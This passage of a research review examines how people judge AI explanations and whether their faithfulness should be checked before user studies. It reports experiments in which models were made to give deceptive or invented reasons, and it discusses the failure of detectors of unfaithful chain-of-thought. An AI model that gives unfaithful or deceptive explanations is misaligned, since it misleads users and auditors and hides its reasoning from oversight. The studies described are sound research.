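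Seventeen people took part, four or five for each of four kinds of explanation, so the results are only suggestive. The three people who trusted their explanations least had all received the low-soundness version. One said of loudness, "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that". This participant could not see the 100 trees, but found it odd that the recommender seemed to judge song after song by a single feature.

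People noticed that something was odd but did not know what was wrong. The low-soundness explanations were highly complete, yet the people who received them rated them as slightly more sound than complete. On average, these people still understood the recommender better than two of the other three groups did, probably because their sheets showed how all its parts fitted together. The unsound explanations seem to have reduced their trust more than their understanding.

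All 17 participants assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although they had a full list of what it used. People who don't keep track of what information a system has will find it hard to notice an overstated explanation.

### Made-up reasons for Eurovision predictions

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, tested explanations for predictions that no AI had made. They gave 80 people the lyrics and a short clip of each of ten old songs from the Eurovision Song Contest, and asked whether each song had finished first or last. Participants then saw predictions presented as an AI's and could change their answers. Half the participants also saw explanations. The researchers had chosen the predictions so that half were wrong. For each explanation, they picked a line of lyrics at random and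 had ChatGPT present it as the main reason for the prediction.

These "bogus explanations" made no clear difference to how often people switched to the AI's prediction. When the prediction differed from their own choice, people in both groups switched to it only 8% of the time on average. Ten of the 40 people without explanations switched at least once, compared with seven of the 40 with them. Because people rarely switched, the experiment could not have shown that bogus explanations make people less willing to follow the AI. It also had no group with faithful explanations.

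The comments are more informative. Participants had been told that the AI was given only the artist, country and lyrics, but some explanations included praise for the singer's delivery or the tempo. None of the 23 people who commented on the explanations objected to this, and two named the melody or the instruments as a basis for the predictions. Only two called the explanations implausible. One person noticed that each explanation was plausible alone but they contradicted each other. As with the loudness complaint, this fault became visible only over several cases.

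### Doctors and a faithfulness score

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors whether they would recommend various image classifiers, all supposedly 97% accurate. Each classifier came with one explanation, a heat map, and a score from 0 to 1 that told participants how faithful the map was.

The researchers drew the maps and made up the scores, so they could pair any map with any score. Some maps marked the part of the image an expert would look at, such as the diseased area of a lung. The researchers call this alignment, which is close to plausibility. Other maps marked an irrelevant part. The scores were either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95).

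One task used chest X-rays, so doctors were the experts. Another used images of monarch butterflies, and the researchers taught only the students to tell males from females. Participants answered on a scale from −2 (reject the model) to 2 (recommend it). The table shows how many points a relevant map or a high score added.

| Participants and task | Relevant map, when the score was high | Relevant map, when the score was low | High score, when the map was relevant | High score, when the map was irrelevant |
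|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays (experts) | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students, butterflies (experts) | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Students, X-rays (laypeople) | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Doctors, butterflies (laypeople) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

A heat map with a score of 0.05 gives almost no information about what the classifier used. Doctors were still 1.11 points more favourable when such a map marked the right part of the lung, so a plausible explanation swayed them even with a warning attached. They may have given the warning some weight, since marking the right part of the lung had less effect when the score was low.

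Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence is weak. Of the four effects of a high score on laypeople, two for doctors judging butterflies and two for students judging X-rays, only the 0.80 for doctors was statistically significant. In any case, the experiment tests whether people use a faithfulness score when they have one. A bank employee has only the explanation and would have to notice the problem unaided.

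### True statements about a wrong diagnosis

The remaining clinical experiment, *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), varied the factual correctness of explanations. In it, 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays. An AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 images without an explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a short written explanation and 20 with both. The explanations came from a real model, and three radiologists rated their factual correctness from 1 to 7. The researchers split the explanations at the median rating and named the four combinations of right or wrong AI suggestions with high or low explanation correctness.

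| AI's finding | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Revealing | Misleading |
| Right | Confusing | Convincing |

More correct explanations did not always help. An explanation can describe a shadow on the lung accurately and still support the wrong diagnosis. When participants read a more correct written explanation for a wrong finding, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. By contrast, poor explanations of wrong findings tended to help people spot the AI's mistake, at least when the explanations included a heat map.

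Participants tended to accept the AI's findings when the explanations were written, even if those explanations were poor. This made them 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heat maps when the AI was right but its explanation was one of the less correct ones, and 6.2 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. They still ranked text highest and thought the AI with heat maps was less accurate, although the same classifier made all the predictions.

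Text and heat maps worked best together. When a good explanation accompanied a right finding, or a poor explanation accompanied a wrong one, participants shown both were 6.3 points more accurate than without an explanation. Some of these differences were barely statistically significant even before adjusting for the number of comparisons, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

### False reasons for news headlines

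In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) deliberately had a model argue for the wrong answer, whereas the model in the X-ray experiment made its own mistakes. They asked 1,192 people to rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) before and after seeing an AI's verdict. Some people saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. About half the verdicts were wrong. The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), covers the 589 people who rated news headlines.

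A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a false reason raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a false reason lowered it by another 0.72. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly less misled.

The claim in both titles that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones is less well supported. Danry and colleagues measured how far people's ratings moved, and ratings can have more room to move after a deceptive explanation. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. The comparison between wrong verdicts given with reasons and those given without does not have this problem.

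False reasons were less persuasive when they would not have supported the verdict even if true. They raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than reasons that would have supported it. For true headlines, the difference was not significant.

In the trivia part of the experiment, the researchers mistakenly marked "The black box in a plane is black" as true. Their "honest" explanation describes matte black paint, while the "deceptive" one correctly describes the box as bright orange. The main results do not depend on this item, but it shows how easily a test of false explanations can count people as right for believing one.

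### One explanation at a time

Users normally see one explanation for an answer and have nothing to compare it with. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, tested how much this matters. They asked 99 people to imagine being reporters who used AI assistants to choose headlines. Most versions of the assistant gave a reason for the headline they suggested, and the researchers had instructed some of these to make up a false reason.

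When participants rated each response separately, their trust did not differ significantly between versions (p = 0.60), and most said they trusted the assistant. When they ranked responses side by side, they placed those with deliberately false reasons lower. Comparing responses evidently helped people notice that something was wrong, but it may not have helped them recognise that an explanation was unfaithful. Sharma and colleagues assumed, without testing, that the ordinary explanations were faithful, and the made-up reasons may simply have read more awkwardly.

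People can also prefer an explanation that does not come from the model. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) showed 136 people an AI's answers to reading-comprehension questions, half of them wrong. Some participants saw highlights calculated from the model, and others saw highlights that people had made to explain the same kind of answer. Participants found the human highlights more helpful, even though these show what a human reader considers relevant rather than what the model used. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the types of explanation, and those who trusted the AI more tended to do worse.

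In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, the persuasive one-sided explanations also came from a different model than the one that answered the questions, so they could match the answering model's reasons only by chance.

### Do visible faults explain the conflict?

Most of these results fit the hypothesis that users rely less on the AI when they can see that an explanation is inaccurate, and that when they can't, the explanation either persuades them or makes no difference.

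| Study | Inaccurate explanation | Could users see the fault? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nourani and colleagues | Taken from another question | Yes, immediately | Less agreement, more errors |
| Kulesza and colleagues | One test standing in for 100 trees | Sometimes, after several songs | Less trust |
| Spillner and colleagues | Built around a random line of lyrics | Rarely | No clear difference |
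| Han and colleagues | Relevant heat map with a low score | Only from the score | Experts more favourable |
| Danry and colleagues | False reason for a wrong verdict | Mainly when the logic was faulty | More belief in the wrong verdict |

The table is weak evidence by itself because it assigns visibility after the results are known. Fok and Weld's list of verifiable explanations has the same weakness. Nourani et al. also confounded faithfulness with plausibility. Kulesza et al. partly did too, since a single repeated test is both less faithful and less believable than 100 trees. Danry et al. and Kayser et al. varied the truth of statements about the world, so their results provide little evidence about faithfulness.

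Comparisons within a single experiment are more convincing. False reasons given for false headlines were less persuasive when their logic was faulty. People rated made-up reasons lower only when they could compare them with other reasons. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on links to sources, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. All three results support the hypothesis.

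In the X-ray experiment, doctors could compare a written explanation with the image in front of them, but they often accepted poor explanations anyway. A fault that users could see has no effect if they don't look for it. Noticing a fault doesn't always help users either. In the cooking experiment, it led people to rely less on an AI that was usually right.

The faults people noticed in these experiments were irrelevance, repetition or contradiction. None of the experiments shows that users can recognise an unfaithful explanation that has none of these faults.

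### A crossed design

Researchers could separate faithfulness from plausibility with two simple loan models, one that refuses applicants with a high debt ratio and one that refuses applicants who write casually. In the first 16 files, the applicants with high debt ratios are exactly the ones who write casually, so the models make the same decisions. Each explanation names one of the two features and describes it correctly.

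| | Explanation names the debt ratio | Explanation names the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses the debt ratio | Faithful and plausible | Unfaithful and implausible |
| Model uses the wording | Unfaithful and plausible | Faithful and implausible |

The researchers randomly assign each participant to one of the four cells. A separate group first rates how sensible the two reasons sound, to confirm that they differ in plausibility. Participants accept or reject each of 16 decisions, half of which are wrong because the bank's policy also counts savings and missed payments. Participants could also say whether the explanation or their existing attitude to AI had influenced them, as in *When AI Persuades* (2026), where 205 people rated their trust in 40 answers with explanations.

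Participants in the two cells of each column see identical files, decisions and explanations, so any difference in their acceptance rates can only be due to chance. Reading more carefully would not help them, because nothing on the screen shows which model made the decision.

The effect of faithfulness can appear only on files where the models disagree. The researchers therefore ask participants to predict the model's decision on eight new files, shown without explanations, in which applicants have high debts but write formally, or have low debts but write casually. People who believe the explanation they saw earlier will use the feature it named, so they will be right if it was faithful and wrong if it was not. People who ignore the explanation and rely on common sense will use the debt ratio in every condition.

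If everyone believed the explanations, the average score would be 100% with faithful ones and 0% with unfaithful ones. If everyone relied on common sense, the average would be 50% with both. Real scores would fall in between and vary widely. With 100 people per cell and a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 points between faithful and unfaithful explanations.

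To test factual correctness separately from faithfulness, the researchers could misstate a background detail that the explanation does not present as a reason, such as the applicant's occupation. Misstating the debt ratio could also make the explanation unfaithful, because the model may have used the real figure.

Finally, participants could edit an application, for example by making the wording formal, and rerun the model. The researchers can count how many people try this without being told to, and how many of them then report that the explanation was wrong.

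## Whether accuracy must be established before users are tested

In the crossed design, the researchers know which explanations are faithful because they built both loan models. With an ordinary language model they don't know, and finding out can require rerunning the model thousands of times. Researchers disagree about whether they must do this before testing users. The dispute is mostly about faithfulness, because a study that counts the factual errors people catch needs a list of those errors.

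### The case for checking first

Mohseni and colleagues (2018), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, argue most directly for establishing accuracy first. They describe an explainable system as three nested layers: the algorithm that produces the explanations at the centre, the interface that displays them around it, and what the whole system should achieve, such as better decisions, on the outside. They recommend testing the algorithm before any study with people, because its errors will affect the outer layers and mislead whoever designs the interface or measures the results.

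Three claims support this order:

- Users often can't tell that an explanation is unfaithful.
- If nobody has checked the explanations, a user study can't show whether a bad result came from the explanations or from their presentation.
- A good result may only mean that the explanations were persuasive.

### Finding the sentence that mattered

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can see how a model uses its own reasoning trace. They collected traces that two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had produced for 15 primary-school word problems. They then deleted one sentence from a trace and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, the deleted one had influenced it. The models always chose the most likely next word, so a change could not be due to random sampling.

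Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence, along with what the target became when the researchers deleted one of four earlier sentences. Participants had to identify the deleted sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. On questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

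This test may exaggerate how badly people misread traces. In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A sensible reader might choose the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres, but deleting it made no difference, presumably because the problem also gave the figure. The right choice was a filler sentence about breaking the problem down step by step. Without it, the model started its next sentence differently but may well have reached the same total. The results are good evidence that people can't tell how a trace affects what the model writes next, but weaker evidence that they would miss what decided the answer.

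People do notice some unfaithful explanations. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports that random explanations lowered people's trust in a classifier that was right 76% of the time, while more faithful explanations did not lower it significantly. But when the classifier was right 97% of the time, adding an explanation lowered people's reported trust whether or not the explanation was faithful, so a fall in trust does not show that people had detected unfaithfulness. Random explanations also look obviously wrong, like the mismatched ones in the cooking experiment by Nourani and colleagues. The claim that users can't tell when an explanation is unfaithful is therefore best supported for explanations that sound sensible, which language models are good at writing.

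### An average that hides two effects

Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, compare evaluating explanations to testing software. Developers test each component alone, then in groups, then as a complete program, and finally check whether the program meets its users' needs. If they ran only the last test, they could learn that the program had failed but not which component was responsible. Similarly, if an employee can't predict a loan model's decisions after reading its explanations, the explanations may be unfaithful, or they may be faithful but presented in a confusing chart.

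Testing a mixture of faithful and unfaithful explanations can also hide what each kind does. Suppose employees read a model's explanations and then predict how it would decide similar applications. The 60% of explanations that are faithful raise their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and the rest lower it by 10. The average change is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points

The researchers report a small gain without learning that the faithful explanations are five times as useful as the average, or that the unfaithful ones do harm. If an update to the model cut the share of faithful explanations to 40%, the gain would become a loss of 2 points, and the researchers wouldn't know why.

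They would also struggle to detect the gain. If scores vary as much as in the loan experiment, where the standard deviation was 16 points, a study needs about 1,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. It would need about 40 per group to detect the 10-point gain from faithful explanations alone.

### When persuasion looks like success

In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation matches the model as closely as its format allows, while a persuasive one matches it less closely in order to suit the reader's knowledge and preferences. If researchers judge explanations by how people respond, an explanation can score well by agreeing with what people already believe, even when those beliefs are wrong. Herman warns that this bias can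 build up across a field, because researchers publish and copy the methods that score best.

*How do I fool you?* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers who measured success by trust would have picked a misleading explanation. Each of 41 domain experts saw either a model that used race and gender or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Only 10% of those who saw an explanation that included race and gender said yes. Those who saw an explanation without race and gender were very likely to say yes, although the model was the same. Each group had only about ten people, so the exact rates are uncertain.

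### Checking after the study

These arguments show that researchers need to know how faithful the explanations were before they interpret the results, but not necessarily before they recruit participants.

Kayser and colleagues sorted the results of their X-ray experiment by how correct each explanation was, and researchers could also sort results by faithfulness. They would save every explanation, later rerun the model on edited versions of each application, and sort the applications by whether the explanation passed this test. For each application, they would then compare the predictions of people who saw the explanation with those of people who didn't. Both groups would have seen the same applications, so differences in difficulty would largely cancel out. In the example above, the researchers would find a gain of 10 points on one set of applications and a loss of 10 on the other.

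Checking faithfulness after the user test has some disadvantages. The researchers can't choose how many faithful explanations to include, and might end up with too few. The faithful ones may also be longer or more sensible than the others, so a difference in how users respond may not be due to faithfulness. If the company that runs the model withdraws it before the check, the researchers can't do the check. If participants are deciding real loans, an unfaithful explanation could harm an applicant before anyone discovers that it is unfaithful.

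### Decisions on single cases

Some researchers doubt that faithfulness always matters. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only if people can use them to verify an answer, and that verifiability matters more than faithfulness for a single, isolated decision. They compare an unfaithful explanation to a justification that a person constructs after reaching an answer by intuition. Such a justification doesn't describe how the person found the answer, but it may still let someone else confirm it. By contrast, a list of all the weights in a large linear model is completely faithful but doesn't help someone check one decision.

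A good objection to requiring a faithfulness check before every user study is that some studies don't depend on faithfulness. A study that measures how many misstated incomes employees catch by checking payslips can show the same thing whether or not the explanations are faithful.

But Fok and Weld limit their claim to decisions on individual cases. They exclude auditing and debugging, and accept that faithful explanations may help people understand an AI's capabilities over time. An employee who reviews 40 files a day will form some idea of how the model works, even if her job is only to check each decision. If the explanations for refusals keep citing holidays when casual wording was the deciding factor, she may decide every file correctly and still tell her manager that the model is too strict about holidays.

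### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives a reason to test people first. It divides evaluations into three levels.

| Level | Who takes part | Example for a loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users doing the real task | Credit officers review applications with the model's explanations |
| Human-grounded | People doing a simplified task | Members of the public predict the model's decision from a short explanation |
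| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program counts the rules in each explanation |

Tests at the last level cost little to run, but they rely on a proxy, a measurable property used in place of the one researchers care about. Counting the rules in an explanation, for example, is useful only if people find explanations with fewer rules easier to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore think that tests without people are most appropriate once studies with people have validated the proxy. They propose building a large table of how much each explanation method helps with each real task, then looking for features of the tasks and methods that predict success. Filling in that table would take a great many user studies.

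This argument applies to proxies for how well people understand an explanation. It applies less to tests of faithfulness, such as removing the holiday from an application, because they measure the model's behaviour directly and need no confirmation from users. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow tests without people when a method is not yet mature or when a study with people would be unethical. A new method that nobody has checked for faithfulness seems a reasonable example of an immature method.

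A faithfulness score can't show whether an explanation is useful. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) makes the same point about fidelity, which researchers often measure as how closely an explanation's predictions match the model's. Only a study with users can show how much fidelity they need to do a real job. Researchers could give employees explanations with fidelity scores of 70%, 80% and 90% and test whether they work better with the higher scores. If they don't, a method that raises the score from 80% to 90% isn't worth adopting.

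### Testing a mock-up

Researchers can also test people before a working explanation method exists. In a mock-up study, the researchers write or draw the explanations themselves, so they control how accurate each one is. Han and colleagues made their heat maps this way, which let participants judge four kinds of explanation that would have been hard to collect in equal numbers from real classifiers.

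A mock-up can show whether a method is worth building. Suppose the bank asks two credit officers to write the best explanations they can for the 60 loan files. If employees catch no more errors with these than with the model's answer alone, a perfect method for generating similar explanations would probably not help either, and the bank can drop the idea. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend explanations written by people as a baseline for much the same reason.

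A good result from a mock-up is less conclusive, because it shows what accurate explanations could achieve but not whether a real method would produce them. If mock-up explanations raised users' accuracy by 10 points, and the finished system matched them only 60% of the time and misled people otherwise, the bank could end up with the 2-point gain in the earlier example. The explanations' accuracy therefore still needs checking, after the first user study but before the bank relies on the finished system.

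Mohseni and colleagues argue for checking the algorithm first, but they used mock-ups themselves. While building an assistant to help people spot fake news, they tried three mock-up designs on a few participants before choosing one. Later user studies revealed a fault in the underlying model. When the team analysed how people thought the assistant worked, they discovered that it was usually more confident about fake news than about true news, because its training data contained unequal amounts of each. The team moved back and forth between testing the algorithm and testing people.

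### Explanations that are true enough

A complete description of a model may be too long to use, so a helpful explanation usually has to leave something out. Sokol and Vogt give the example of an underground map, which shows the stations and where to change trains but distorts distances and directions. Passengers can still find their way because they don't need the distances. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, likewise suggest that a simplified account may be enough for some of the people a decision affects. Mohseni and colleagues removed words with very low importance scores from their fake-news explanations to make them easier to read, knowing that this made the explanations somewhat less faithful.

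The map is safe to use because its designers know what they distorted and what passengers will use it for. It could badly mislead someone planning a walk between two stations. Researchers who simplify an explanation need the same knowledge. Herman suggests they get it by describing the model first and simplifying the description afterwards. For example, a researcher might build a decision tree with 40 levels that closely matches a model's decisions, then remove everything below the tenth level. A computer can measure how well each version matches the model, and only the shorter one needs to be tested with people. If the full tree gives the same decision as the model 98% of the time and the shorter one 91%, the researchers know that simplifying the tree reduced agreement by 7 percentage points.

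An explanation can do harm by omission even when everything in it is true. Martens and colleagues describe a bank that tells a woman her loan would have been approved if she had earned more, held her job for longer and asked for less. The bank deliberately doesn't mention that it would also have approved the loan if she were a man. The advice may accurately describe how the model behaves and even help her get a loan, but an auditor who relied on it would miss the discrimination. Whether an explanation is true enough therefore depends on what someone will use it for. Jacovi and Goldberg also hold this view when they recommend judging faithfulness by degree.

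### When checking is least reliable

Strictly requiring accuracy to be established first also assumes that researchers can check it. Suzuki and Wang's proof suggests that complete faithfulness sometimes cannot be achieved, and the tests for partial faithfulness are far from perfect. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines methods for detecting unfaithful reasoning from a model's output and finds that scores from most of them largely reflected whether the model's answer was right, not whether its reasoning was faithful. The best kind of detector, a language model asked to judge the reasoning, did worse when the answers were wrong.

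That is a serious problem for research on scrutiny, because scrutiny matters most when the answer is wrong. A bank that used such a detector to select faithful explanations for a study would make most of its mistakes on the wrongful refusals. It would do better to edit the applications and rerun the model, because this gives direct evidence about a particular influence. This takes more work, so the bank needs to decide which influences matter before the study starts.

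### What researchers check in practice

In *Position*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) take a view between the two sides, holding that faithfulness is necessary in most cases but not sufficient. Their exception is a user who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular answer, which is close to the case that Fok and Weld describe. They don't think research has to follow a fixed order. In their view, a team can start from a practical need, a definition or a property such as faithfulness, as long as it eventually makes the goals, checks and user tests fit together.

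They also had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences. About 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study, so at most 11% can have done both. These figures are approximate. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, so the figures may understate how often explanations are tested on users. The figures still suggest that researchers who check faithfulness seldom go on to test whether the explanations help anyone.

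Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people, most of them academics, who had used methods for explaining a model after the fact. Eight of them (23.5%) had not evaluated their explanations. Five of the eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched what they expected, and the other three weren't sure. The researchers present this as a failure to evaluate faithfulness, but the survey asked how people had evaluated "correctness", which respondents could have taken to mean something other than faithfulness.

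The share who had never tested faithfulness may well be higher than 23.5%. The most common method, used by 15 of the 34, was to compare the explanations with expert knowledge. That tests whether an explanation is plausible or factually correct, not whether it is faithful.

### Matching the check to the claim

Much of the disagreement disappears once researchers say what their study is supposed to show. The table lists four common claims and what each requires.

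| Claim | What to verify first | What the study can vary | What can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can check the answer | Which answers are right and which statements in the explanations are true | Planted errors, links to sources, format | Faithfulness |
| Users understand the model | How the model responds to the inputs users will be asked about, and whether the explanations fit those responses | Faithful and deliberately unfaithful explanations, level of detail | Whether the model's answers are right |
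| Users can audit the model for bias | Whether the model is biased, and whether the explanations show it | Strength of the bias, whether explanations mention it, unbiased models for comparison | Whether users like the explanations |
| Users like the explanation | Nothing about accuracy | Wording, length, format | Faithfulness and factual correctness |

The loan experiment with 600 participants tests the first claim, so its researchers don't need to know whether the explanations are faithful. If employees catch more errors with the explanations, the bank can use that result even if the explanations don't describe how the model reached its decisions.

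When researchers test whether explanations help people understand a model, checking the explanations' accuracy matters less if people do well than if they do badly. In the husky experiment, people's better predictions were evidence that the heat maps contained real information about the classifier. If people had done no better than with the control maps, the researchers couldn't have told whether the maps were unfaithful or people had misread them. A team that expects its explanations might fail should therefore check their accuracy first, so that it can interpret a failure.

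Checking accuracy first is most important for an audit, because the result can make the user study pointless. Suppose the bank wants to know whether employees can tell from Gemma 3 27B's explanations that casual wording affects its decisions. When tone changes a decision, the model's reasoning almost never mentions it, so employees would usually have nothing to notice. Paying 600 people $15 each to read these explanations would cost $9,000 before bonuses, for a result the bank could have predicted. The bank would learn more by letting employees reword applications and rerun the model, then counting how many discover the bias.

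An auditor also has to choose the right check. In *How do I fool you?*, participants saw a fidelity score with each explanation, but the explanations that left out race and gender still misled them. An explanation can imitate a model's decisions well without mentioning race if it uses details correlated with race, such as a postcode. The auditor needs to change the applicant's race, keep everything else the same, and see whether the decision changes.

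Studies of what users like have the least need to check that the explanations are accurate, provided the researchers make claims only about what users like. Participants in *HIVE* (2021), a study of explanations for image classifiers, preferred a model with explanations to one without, although they found 60% of the explanations for its wrong predictions convincing. Their preference would still be a fact about users if every explanation were unfaithful.

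In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations should fit the way users think, and that researchers have paid too much attention to fidelity. They interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake online reviews, then had a language model write explanations based on the signs those people looked for, such as whether a review described a real experience in detail. In a study with 166 participants, these explanations were rated higher than highlighted words for understandability, satisfaction, trust and persuasiveness. The ratings are good evidence that people like explanations written in their own terms, but people will tend to find such explanations sensible whether or not the classifier uses the same signs. To claim that the explanations help people understand why the classifier flagged a review, the researchers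 would first have to add or remove the details an explanation mentions and see whether the classifier's output changes.
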